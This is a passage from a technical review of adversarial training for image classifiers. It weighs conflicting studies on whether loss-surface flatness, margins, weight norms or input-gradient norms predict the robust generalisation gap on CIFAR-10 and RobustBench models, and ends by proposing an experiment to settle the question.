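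Among the eight, however, the sharpest model had the lowest robust loss and the flattest had the highest. Spearman's correlation between average-case flatness and robust loss is about −0.8. The flattest model is unusual because its loss is high even on unaltered images, but without it the correlation is still about −0.7. Eight models with different architectures and training data are too few to establish a reverse relationship, but they suggest that the strong correlation in the main study depends on including networks that had overfitted.

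### Later evidence

Several later papers compared loss surfaces when they introduced new training methods. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plotted the robust loss around the weights of PreAct ResNet-18s and found that its own method had the flattest surface and the best robust generalisation. Two of the compared methods that attack each training image with a single step instead of several had surfaces with abrupt changes. Such changes are a sign of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

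The method in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) replaces fixed labels with softer targets. Its loss surface was flatter than that of plain adversarial training, although its average loss on the original labels was higher. The method in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) had a flatter loss surface and better robust accuracy than TRADES.

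These results agree with the earlier studies but add little weight. Each comparison comes from researchers promoting the method that came out flattest, and the evidence consists of plots, which have the weaknesses that Stutz and colleagues pointed out. A flat surface can also mean something else in this literature. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) presents flatter plots as evidence of robustness, but its plots show how the loss responds to changes in the image, not the weights.

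Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how sharply the activation function bends at zero, measured by its largest second derivative. With three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was highest when this value was between 4 and 10. The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was lowest in the same range.

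The agreement is striking, but Yu and colleagues measured the curvature on networks trained in the standard way, so they did not test whether the robust loss was flattest in that range. They also trained only one network adversarially for each setting. Their results cast doubt on the apparent advantage of SiLU, which they call Swish. A ResNet-18 trained with a different adversarial method reached 48.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with SiLU, compared with 51.4% with ReLU. Stutz and colleagues had found that SiLU did better than ReLU, so whether it helps probably depends on the rest of the training recipe.

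Sharpening may not be a general feature of adversarial training. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In standard training, it usually rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then oscillated around that level. In adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then trended downward as it oscillated. When they replaced the adversarial alterations with small random ones, the pattern again resembled that of standard training, so the constant change in the images does not by itself explain the decline.

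This does not directly contradict the 2020 and 2021 studies. Feng and Paudice used squared loss instead of cross-entropy, a constant learning rate, and all the training images at every step. They also held the altered images fixed when computing the curvature, and did not compare the curvature with robust generalisation. In the earlier studies, the sharpening began after a cut in the learning rate, so it may depend on the learning-rate schedule as well as the adversary.

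## Evidence that flatness is weak and other indicators are stronger

Stutz and colleagues compared just over 70 networks, most of them variants of one ResNet-18 recipe. Kim and colleagues compared 1,344 and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Among these networks, those with a flatter robust loss tended to have larger robust generalisation gaps. The best predictors of the gap were how closely a network fitted its altered training images and, among networks that fitted them about equally well, the size of the input gradient.

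### The pool of networks

Kim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and varied eight settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, wide ResNets with 28 and 34 layers |
| Training method | Standard, plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Optimiser | SGD, SGD with the flattening method of Wu and colleagues |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
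| Data augmentation | None, random crops and flips |
| Extra training images | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

Standard training involves no attack, so the number of steps applies only to the other three methods. This gives seven combinations of method and steps, and 3 × 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344 networks, 192 of them trained with the standard method.

The early-stopped networks probably come from the same runs as the final ones. MAIR's *Make your AI Robust*, the guide to the software and networks that the researchers released, provides both the best and the last weights of each run. If the study used these, it contains 672 runs with two snapshots of each. The guide also shows one failed combination, a 34-layer network trained with MART and the flattening method without extra images, which has a robust accuracy of exactly 10%, or chance level.

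For each network, the researchers measured the robust generalisation gap with ten steps of PGD and computed the indicators on the whole training set. They usually computed indicators that depend on images twice, once on unaltered images and once on images altered by PGD. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on training images, but none exceeded 65% on test images.

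### Varying one setting or holding it fixed

The study uses two statistics besides the overall τ. One is the ψ of Jiang and colleagues, which compares networks that differ in a single setting. Kim and colleagues argue that it can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which every group shows one trend but the combined data show no trend or the opposite one. Four invented networks illustrate the problem:

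| Network | Extra images | Batch size | Gap | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Small | 40 points | 1 |
| B | No | Large | 44 points | 2 |
| C | Yes | Small | 20 points | 5 |
| D | Yes | Large | 24 points | 6 |

Two pairs of networks differ only in batch size: A and B, and C and D. In both pairs, the network with the larger gap has the higher indicator, so ψ for batch size is a perfect 1. In the other four pairs, which differ in extra images, the network with the larger gap has the lower indicator, so τ over all four networks is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. The indicator therefore fails on the change that affects the gap more, since extra images change it by 20 points and batch size by only 4.

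The second statistic, π, holds one setting fixed and lets all the others vary:

$$\pi_k=\text{average, over the values } v \text{ of setting } k, \text{ of } \tau \text{ among all networks with setting } k=v$$

In the example, fixing the batch size at "small" leaves A and C, and fixing it at "large" leaves B and D. The indicator orders both pairs wrongly, so π for batch size is −1.

π is useful for finding indicators that work only under certain conditions, such as within one architecture. However, fixing a setting with two values still leaves about half the pool, so π is often close to the overall τ. Like τ, it can reward an indicator for detecting the one setting that affects the gap most. It is also an average, so the objection of Dziugaite and colleagues that averages hide failures applies to it as well.

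Kim and colleagues also distrust ψ because the τ values behind it vary so much. Some of that variation arises because, when a setting has two values, each comparison involves only two networks, so τ can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. For the number of attack steps, for example, the loss on altered images has a ψ of −0.86, which means that τ is −1 in 93% of comparisons. The standard deviation is still 0.51, because the other 7% have a τ of 1. A large spread therefore does not by itself show that an indicator is unreliable.

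### The overall scores

The table gives each indicator's τ with the robust generalisation gap over the whole pool. A dash means the indicator has only one version. Earlier theory or experiments suggest a negative τ for the probability margin and boundary thickness, and a positive τ for every other indicator. All four flatness measures are higher for sharper networks.

| Indicator | τ, unaltered images | τ, altered images |
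|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.03 | – |
| Path norm | 0.35 | – |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | – |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | – |
| Distance from the starting weights | 0.18 | – |
| Cross-entropy | −0.23 | −0.78 |
| Probability margin | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Inverse margin | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | – |
| Output change under attack (KL divergence) | −0.45 | – |
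| Local Lipschitzness | −0.23 | – |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Estimated sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| Average-case flatness | – | −0.36 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.34 |
| Weight-gradient norm | 0.07 | −0.32 |

Ten of these values are larger than 0.3 in size, and seven of the ten have the opposite sign to the one expected.

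### Weight norms work within one architecture

One indicator multiplies the squared Frobenius norms of all $d$ layers, each the sum of a layer's squared weights, and takes the logarithm:

$$\log\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\|W_i\|_F^2$$

This measure adds a term for each layer, so its total depends heavily on depth. It ranged from about 50 to 100 for the ResNet-18s and from 140 to 200 for the 28-layer networks, regardless of their generalisation gaps. When models are compared only within a single architecture, its average τ rises from 0.18 to 0.37, and the average τ for distance from the starting weights rises from 0.18 to 0.32. For the product of spectral norms, τ stays near zero (0.03). Kim and colleagues found no condition under which that measure worked well, which is consistent with its failures in the random-label test and in standard training.

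The path norm does not need this restriction. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones and adds up the outputs:

$$\text{path norm}=\sum_i f(\mathbf 1;\,w^2)_i$$

Its τ is 0.35 both overall and within one architecture, and it rises to 0.63 among networks with low loss on their altered training images.

All 1,344 networks used SGD with the same learning-rate schedule, so the result of Kim and colleagues may not hold for a pool with several optimisers. In standard training, Zhang and Louis gave a growing share of FashionMNIST images random labels, and a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the path norm's trend as that share grew. In another experiment, after a ResNet-50 had fitted all its training images, its path norm slowly declined under SGD but kept rising under Adam at the same learning rate, although test error remained on a similar scale.

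### Larger margins go with larger gaps

The two strongest correlations in the study are for the cross-entropy and the probability margin on altered training images. The probability margin is the probability $p_y$ of the correct class minus the highest probability of a wrong one, averaged over the images:

$$\text{probability margin}=\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[p_y(x)-\max_{i\ne y}p_i(x)\big]$$

If a network gives an altered image of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the margin is 0.5. Larger margins on the training data went with larger generalisation gaps (τ = 0.79), and so did lower cross-entropy (τ = −0.78). Researchers usually expect the reverse.

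This correlation is partly arithmetic, as with robust training error in the study by Stutz and colleagues. A network with small margins on altered training images gets many of them wrong, so its gap cannot be very large. But the correlation does not depend on networks with no robustness, because cross-entropy still scores −0.76 among networks with low adversarial loss.

Kim and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. They point out that the networks with high robust test accuracy had a cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1.0 on altered training images, so the networks that fit those images most closely were not the most robust. This matches what happens in robust overfitting, but a correlation across trained networks cannot show that a wide margin causes the harm. Across the whole pool, wider margins went with higher robust test accuracy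 (τ = 0.60), so a wide margin is not in itself a sign of a bad network.

The inverse margin's τ of 0.35 on altered images is hard to interpret because the measure ignores whether the margin is positive or negative. It is $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin that a tenth of the training images fall below. A network with a $\gamma$ of −0.9, which gets at least a tenth of its images badly wrong, therefore scores the same as one with a $\gamma$ of 0.9.

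### Boundary thickness

Distance to the decision boundary ignores how quickly the network's confidence changes near it. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Start from a training image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class $i$, and attack it towards a random other class $j$ to get $x_s$. Then move along the straight line between them and measure the length of the stretch where the probability of $i$ exceeds that of $j$ by between 0 and 0.75:

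$$\text{thickness}=\mathbb E\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1\mathbf 1\big[0<p_i(x(t))-p_j(x(t))<0.75\big]\,dt\Big]$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and weight vector $w$, this thickness is $\ln 7/\|w\|$, or about $1.95/\|w\|$. A weight vector of length 4 gives a thickness of 0.49. Doubling the weights and the bias halves the thickness to 0.24 but doesn't move the boundary, so every prediction and every distance to the boundary stays the same. Thickness therefore partly measures how confident the classifier is.

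Yang, Khanna and colleagues trained networks adversarially with different learning rates, weight penalties, early stopping and augmentation that cuts patches out of images. They included only networks with more than 90% accuracy on unaltered training images. Networks with thicker decision boundaries tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, while the ordinary margin did not distinguish the networks.

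In the larger pool, thickness had a τ of −0.02. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, because thickness predicted the gap well for plain adversarial training, the only method in the earlier comparison, but not for TRADES or MART. Even for plain adversarial training, τ can be no stronger than about −0.44, given the average of −0.17 and standard deviation of 0.15 they report across the four training methods. Training method may not be the whole explanation, since among networks with low adversarial loss the average τ within a training method is −0.61 and varies little between methods.

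### Smoothness does not ensure a small gap

One smoothness measure is the largest change in the network's output probabilities that PGD can find, measured by KL divergence. TRADES reduces this quantity during training. The other is local Lipschitzness, the output change relative to the size of the alteration:

$$\text{local Lipschitzness}=\mathbb E_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty}\right]$$

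*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical case for smoothness. It found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031 on adversarial alterations. It also proved that when classes are at least $2r$ apart, a smooth function can classify every image correctly under any alteration up to size $r$. The function used in the proof scores each class by its distance from the image and picks the nearest. An alteration of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, too little to make a wrong class strictly nearer.

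The proof shows that a smooth and robust classifier exists, but not that training will find one that works on new images. In the same paper, plain adversarial training, TRADES and a method with extra unlabelled images produced the smoothest and most robust networks, yet all three had large generalisation gaps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a more extreme case, using networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. After 3,000 epochs without augmentation, these networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on test images.

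Kim and colleagues found negative correlations for both measures, −0.45 for KL divergence and −0.23 for local Lipschitzness, so smoother networks tended to have larger gaps. Networks with no robustness probably contribute to this, because their outputs change a great deal under attack but they fail on training and test images alike, which leaves almost no gap. Among networks with low adversarial loss, the correlation for local Lipschitzness disappears (0.04). Kim and colleagues suggest that smoothing a network beyond a certain point can harm robust generalisation, although they did not find that local Lipschitzness by itself does so. In experiments by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, adding dropout to TRADES both narrowed the gap and made the network smoother on test images.

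### Flatness

Estimated sharpness is a quick version of worst-case flatness. It changes the weights in a single step of length 0.1, in the direction that raises the loss most. Its τ is −0.07 on unaltered images and −0.22 on altered ones. Measuring the weight change relative to the size of the weights gives 0.04 and −0.25, so the original measure's lack of scale invariance does not explain the weak result.

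Average-case flatness is a more direct test of Stutz and colleagues' claim. Kim and colleagues used Stutz's definition and found a τ of −0.36, meaning sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps. The corresponding figure among the 19 methods in the earlier study was 0.67.

The exception is PAC-Bayes flatness on altered images. This measure adds Gaussian noise to the weights and finds the highest noise level $\sigma'$ at which the error rises by less than ten percentage points on average. The indicator is $1/\sigma'$, so a higher value means the network tolerates less noise and is sharper, although the study's appendix describes a higher value as flatter. The indicator's τ of 0.59 therefore has the sign that supporters of flatness expect.

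However, Kim and colleagues attribute the score to how well the measure separates robust networks from non-robust ones. Non-robust networks scored below 5 and robust ones above 5. This is probably because error cannot exceed 100%. If a network already misclassifies 95% of altered training images, no amount of noise can raise its error by ten points, so it counts as extremely flat. Its gap is also close to zero, because it does almost as badly on training images as on test images. The indicator then ranks such a network correctly against every robust one without measuring the shape of the loss surface. Among networks with low adversarial loss, its τ drops to 0.26.

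### The input-gradient norm

The input-gradient norm is the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

$$\text{input-gradient norm}=\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x;w),y)\|_2\big]$$

Kim and colleagues found that **a larger input gradient on the training images goes with a smaller robust generalisation gap**, with a τ of −0.42 over the whole pool. One might expect the opposite, because a small gradient means that small changes to the image barely affect the loss.

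Other indicators score higher overall, but they may do so only because they reflect how closely a network fits its training data. Jiang and colleagues had dealt with this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss. That is difficult here because TRADES and MART minimise different losses from plain adversarial training. Kim and colleagues instead sorted the finished networks into groups whose cross-entropy on altered training images differed by at most 0.1, computed τ within each group and averaged the results:

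| Indicator | Average τ among networks with similar adversarial loss |
|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm, unaltered images | −0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, unaltered images | −0.25 |
| Number of weights | −0.23 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, altered images | −0.19 |
| Probability margin, altered images | 0.13 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.12 |
| Input-gradient norm, altered images | −0.12 |

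This is the main reason they single out the input gradient. The probability margin falls from 0.79 to 0.13, while the input-gradient norm keeps most of its strength. The norm is still a modest predictor, because with a τ of −0.35 its reversed ranking orders about two thirds of pairs correctly. The number of weights, which only identifies the architecture, reaches −0.23.

The negative sign has a possible explanation in the formula for cross-entropy. With $p_k$ the probability of class $k$, $f_k$ its score and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others,

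$$\nabla_x\,\ell=\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x f_k$$

When a network is almost certain of the correct answer, every factor $p_k-y_k$ is close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes even if the scores respond strongly to the image. A small gradient on training images may therefore reflect overconfidence on those images rather than a smooth function. However, the gradient appears to contain some information beyond how well the network fits unaltered images. If it didn't, the ordinary cross-entropy should also predict the gap within these groups, but its average τ there is just 0.03.

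Combining indicators helps. For networks with a cross-entropy below 1.5 on altered training images, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear formula for the gap in percentage points:

$$\text{predicted gap}=57.32-514.11\times\text{input-gradient norm}-23.87\times\text{adversarial cross-entropy}$$

For a network with a gradient norm of 0.02 and a cross-entropy of 0.5, the formula predicts a gap of 35.1 points. Raising the gradient norm to 0.03 lowers the prediction to 30.0. The formula's τ with the true gap is 0.81, while cross-entropy alone has a τ of 0.76 in absolute value. On networks left out of the fitting, adding the input gradient raised τ from 0.72 to 0.77, and adding PAC-Bayes flatness on altered images raised it to 0.81. Flatness can therefore improve a prediction even though most flatness measures do poorly by themselves.

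Penalising large input gradients can still improve robustness, so these findings are not a reason to make gradients larger in training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised large input gradients on unaltered ImageNet images and reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for a leading form of adversarial training that needs more computation. The penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activation functions. A penalty can make a network much more robust than standard training does, even though small gradients go with a large gap among networks that are mostly adversarially trained. In the pool of Kim and colleagues, smaller gradients also went with slightly higher robust test accuracy (τ = −0.17).

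### Published models and stronger attacks

To test whether their results extend beyond their own networks, Kim and colleagues computed the indicators for more than 100 RobustBench models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some of the models were transformers, and some had been trained on synthetic images. The cross-entropy, the probability margin and the input-gradient norm predicted the gap on all three datasets. Kim and colleagues counted a result as consistent if τ was at least 0.25 in absolute value.

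Weight norms again depended on architecture, although less clearly:

| Indicator and dataset | τ over all models | Average τ within one architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Path norm, CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Only the correlation of 0.55 is steady across architectures. There were too few ImageNet models to make the same comparison. The published models also lack full training details, such as whether their developers used early stopping, so it is impossible to check which training settings drive the correlations.

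The main study used ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs, so they ran it on 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench instead. The generalisation gaps under the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions.

### What remains untested

Kim and colleagues stress that no indicator is perfect and warn against calling one model better than another because it scores better on some measure. They acknowledge that they tested only ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with one kind of limit on the alterations.

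Later work has built on the study more than it has tested it. Xu and Zhang cite it as evidence that no single measure can perfectly estimate robust generalisation, which is part of their case for an index that combines weight norms with curvature. They did not test the index on a pool like the study's. Zhang and Louis make the most relevant criticism from 2025, but their experiments used standard training.

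A larger check is now possible. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models in RobustBench, across four combinations of dataset and limit. The trained networks from the original study are also public, but MAIR lists the code for the indicators as still to be added.

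## Why the studies disagree

Stutz and colleagues found that flatter networks were more robust on new images, while Kim and colleagues found that flatter networks tended to have larger robust generalisation gaps. The two studies defined average-case flatness in almost the same way, but they differed in what they tried to predict, which networks they compared and which images they used to measure flatness. Most of the conflict, however, comes from how closely each network had fitted its training data. Among networks with similar robust training loss, neither study's results show much of a link between average-case flatness and the gap.

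### The choice of target

Stutz and colleagues mainly correlated flatness with robust test loss, while Kim and colleagues correlated it with the gap in robust error. These two targets can rank networks in opposite orders, because a network that fails on every altered image has a high test loss but no gap.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with robust test accuracy as the target. The table gives τ over all 1,344 networks:

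| Indicator | τ with the gap | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, altered images | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Inverse margin, altered images | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Cross-entropy, altered images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Local Lipschitzness | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Weight-gradient norm, unaltered images | 0.07 | 0.37 |
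| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Input-gradient norm, unaltered images | −0.42 | −0.17 |

Despite its name, average-case flatness is higher for sharper networks, so its two negative correlations mean that flatter networks tended to have both higher robust accuracy and larger gaps. If Kim and colleagues had chosen accuracy as their main target, their result for this measure would have agreed with Stutz and colleagues' result.

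An indicator of poor generalisation should have opposite signs in the two columns, because a large gap is bad and high accuracy is good. Here the signs mostly match, which suggests that the more accurate networks in this pool tended to have larger gaps. The reverse holds among the 19 main methods of Stutz and colleagues, where τ between robust test error and the gap is about 0.6. The choice of target should therefore matter much less for their results. Six of their methods are enough to check this:

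| Training method | Average-case flatness | Robust test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% | 5.7 |
| Method of Wu and colleagues | 0.35 | 54.3% | 11.2 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 56.7% | 40.9 |
| Added rotation task | 0.33 | 57.1% | 12.1 |
| MART | 0.73 | 61.0% | 40.2 |
| Baseline | 1.21 | 62.8% | 52.1 |

Six networks form 15 pairs. Against test error, flatness gets two pairs wrong: the rotation task is flatter than TRADES and than the method of Wu and colleagues, but has a higher error than either. Against the gap, it also gets two pairs wrong: the rotation task against the method of Wu and colleagues, and TRADES against MART. Both calculations give

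$$\tau=\frac{13-2}{15}\approx 0.73$$

The choice of target changes what we can conclude about flatness from the results of Kim and colleagues. But Stutz and colleagues would have found a positive correlation with either target, so the choice does not resolve the dispute by itself.

### Networks with no robustness

Kim and colleagues' pool includes 192 networks with standard training, which have almost no robust accuracy and almost no gap. These networks can produce a correlation by themselves. If they also count as sharp, they push both τ values for average-case flatness below zero.

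Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on altered training images, which is their robust training loss. The correlations with the gap changed a great deal:

| Indicator | τ, all networks | τ, robust training loss at most 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, altered images | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Estimated sharpness, unaltered images | −0.07 | −0.26 |
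| Estimated sharpness, altered images | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Inverse margin, altered images | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Probability margin, unaltered images | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Input-gradient norm, unaltered images | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Cross-entropy, altered images | −0.78 | −0.76 |

Including networks with no robustness had inflated some correlations and hidden others. Among robust networks, wide margins on unaltered images are strongly linked to large robust gaps. Standard-trained networks hide this link because they have wide margins but almost no robust gap.

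The smaller pool is also the fairer comparison with the earlier study. Stutz and colleagues published results for 74 networks, all of which would have qualified for the smaller pool because their robust training losses ranged from 0.06 to 1.39. Across those networks, the published values give a τ of about 0.55 between average-case flatness and the gap. The two studies' τ values for their full pools therefore differ by 0.91, and removing the non-robust networks reduces that difference by less than a quarter.

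No single training setting accounts for the rest either. Within the smaller pool, Kim and colleagues also held each setting fixed in turn. The average τ for average-case flatness was −0.17 when they fixed the architecture, −0.22 when they fixed the training method and −0.14 when they fixed the use of extra images. It came close to zero only when they fixed the data augmentation (−0.04) or the number of attack steps (0.02). Even in those two cases, the reported spread implies a τ of no more than about 0.2 for either value of the setting.

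It is unclear how much of the link between flatness and robust accuracy depends on the non-robust networks. In the full pool, with the number of attack steps fixed, the correlation between flatness and accuracy had an average τ of −0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.38, so the link was strong in one group of networks and weak or absent in another.

### Early stopping

Stutz and colleagues trained their networks to the end, whereas half of the networks in the later study stopped early. This could matter because flatness in the earlier study mostly reflects how much the last part of training raised robust test error. Across the 19 main methods, the average-case flatness of the fully trained network correlates with the number of points by which early stopping would lower its robust test error (τ = 0.52), but only weakly with the error that remains after early stopping (τ = −0.11).

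The final errors show the same thing. The ten methods with the lowest robust test error all have an average-case flatness of 0.57 or less, and the other nine all have 0.65 or more. Flatness separates the two groups perfectly but predicts error poorly within them, with a τ of 0.07 among the ten and −0.28 among the nine. Splitting methods by error weakens any correlation within the groups, but a generally useful indicator should keep some of it. Among the eight early-stopped RobustBench models in the same study, flatness has a τ of −0.46 with robust test error and −0.04 with the gap.

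Early stopping does not explain the disagreement. If it did, flatness would have predicted small gaps among the fully trained networks of Kim and colleagues, and it did not. In the smaller pool, τ for average-case flatness was about −0.17 both with and without early stopping. Early stopping did affect the result for estimated sharpness on unaltered images, but in the opposite direction to the one this explanation requires. Sharper networks had clearly smaller gaps without early stopping (τ between −0.5 and −0.6), and the correlation was close to zero with it.

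### How each study measured flatness

Both studies measured average-case flatness with the same number and size of random weight changes. Kim and colleagues attacked the altered networks with ten steps of PGD instead of twenty, but this difference is unlikely to reverse a ranking.

A more important difference is that Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on the same test images as robust loss, while Kim and colleagues measured it on the training set. Late in adversarial training, a network classifies most altered training images correctly with near certainty but makes confident mistakes on test images. A weight change may therefore affect its loss quite differently on the two sets, so the same network could look flat on one and sharp on the other.

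This probably explains only part of the conflict, because flatness on training images still predicted robust test loss in the earlier study, though less closely. Stutz and colleagues showed this in a plot without giving a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how much weaker the relationship was.

Kim and colleagues' other flatness measures differ more from the earlier study's. PAC-Bayes flatness tracks the error rate instead of the loss and adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight. Estimated sharpness on altered images appears to reuse the alterations found for the original weights, which can make the robust loss look flatter than it is. These choices can reverse the result even for the same networks and target. Sharper networks had lower robust accuracy when sharpness was measured by average-case flatness (τ = −0.42), but higher robust accuracy when it was measured by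 PAC-Bayes flatness on altered images (τ = 0.61). Estimated sharpness relative to weight size has a τ of 0.33 on unaltered images and −0.21 on altered ones.

The studies also handle batch normalisation differently. When Kim and colleagues computed PAC-Bayes flatness, they merged each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it, which changes the size of the weights that receive the noise. They note that no exact method of merging works for all architectures and activation functions. Stutz and colleagues changed only the weights outside the batch-normalisation layers.

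The size of the weight change seems to matter less than how each study searched for it. In Stutz and colleagues' baseline network, the weights have a total length of about 33, so the worst-case limit of 0.003 times that length permits a change of about 0.1. Kim and colleagues took a single step of the same length for estimated sharpness. However, Stutz and colleagues searched for longer and over weights and images jointly, which was much more likely to find a harmful change.

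The size of the limit on weight perturbations matters at the extremes. When it was very small, Stutz and colleagues could hardly distinguish the effect of robust overfitting from ordinary fluctuations during training. When it was large, worst-case flatness quickly reached values too extreme for comparing networks.

### Training error is part of the gap

Because the gap subtracts robust training error, any quantity that reflects how well a network has fitted its training data will correlate with it, even if that quantity contains no information about new images. Two of the networks of Stutz and colleagues illustrate this:

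| | Strongest rotation task | Batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust test error | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Robust training error | 53.3% | 24.5% |
| Gap | 5.7 points | 34.5 points |
| Robust training loss | 1.24 | 0.46 |
| Average-case flatness | 0.29 | 1.41 |

The two networks are equally robust on test images, but the gap between training and test robustness is six times as large for one as for the other, entirely because that network is more robust on the training images. Robust training loss and flatness both correctly indicate which network has the larger gap, but this doesn't help anyone choose between them.

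The linear formula with the input gradient was one of a series that Kim and colleagues fitted to measure how much each indicator helps predict the gap when robust training loss is already known. For the networks with a robust training loss of at most 1.5, they predicted the gap from that loss and one other indicator at a time, and recorded R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains. The least useful indicators gave an R² of 0.86. Adding a variable to such a formula cannot lower R², so robust training loss alone explains at most about 86% of the variation.

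| Added indicator | R² for the gap | R² for robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm, unaltered images | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Probability margin, altered images | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, unaltered images | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, altered images | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Estimated sharpness relative to weight size, unaltered images | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Average-case flatness | 0.87 | 0.12 |
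| Path norm | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Lowest value for any indicator | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The input-gradient norm raises R² from about 0.86 to 0.91, which means it explains about a third of the variation that training loss leaves unexplained. Average-case flatness explains very little of it.

In the second column, robust training loss explains almost none of the variation in robust accuracy among these networks, and the input gradient adds only a little. PAC-Bayes flatness on altered images adds more than any other indicator. This is the best evidence for flatness in the study by Kim and colleagues, but R² does not show whether flatter networks were more accurate. Among networks with similar robust training loss, those that PAC-Bayes flatness rated as sharper had smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what supporters of flatness expect.

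The same comparison is possible for the earlier study, because Stutz and colleagues published the robust training loss of every network. Sorting their 74 networks into bands 0.1 wide, as Kim and colleagues did with theirs, leaves 268 pairs of networks in the same band. Average-case flatness orders 131 of these pairs correctly by their gap and 134 wrongly, and the other three are ties. The table shows its τ with the gap in each study:

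| Networks compared | Stutz and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All networks | 0.55 | −0.36 |
| Robust training loss at most 1.5 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Similar robust training loss | −0.01 | −0.12 |

The difference between the studies shrinks from 0.91 to 0.11. τ among the 74 networks also falls, from about 0.45 to 0.05, when the target is robust test error. In that pool, the closely fitted networks were usually the sharp ones, so flatness could predict the generalisation gap well without adding any information beyond robust training loss.

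There are two reasons for caution. First, with 1,000 test images, a robust error of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gaps for the 13 networks in the largest band all lie between 49.8 and 54.5 points, so much of their order may be due to chance. Second, a flatter loss surface might itself prevent a close fit, in which case comparing only networks with equal training loss would hide a real effect of flatness.

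### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would compare adversarially trained networks that have reached the same robust training loss. It could work as follows:

1. **Training.** Train at least 50 networks adversarially, combining the settings of both studies. From Stutz and colleagues come the regularisers, activation functions and learning-rate schedules, and from Kim and colleagues the larger architectures and the combinations of settings. Leave out standard training.
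2. **Matching.** Regularly attack every network with the same version of PGD on the same unaugmented training images. Save its weights when its robust training loss reaches 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. This rule treats all methods alike, whatever loss they minimise.
3. **Indicators.** Compute average-case flatness, PAC-Bayes flatness and the input-gradient norm on training images. Measure flatness again on held-out images that play no part in the final test.
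4. **Targets.** Measure robust error with AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which reduces the standard error to about half a point.

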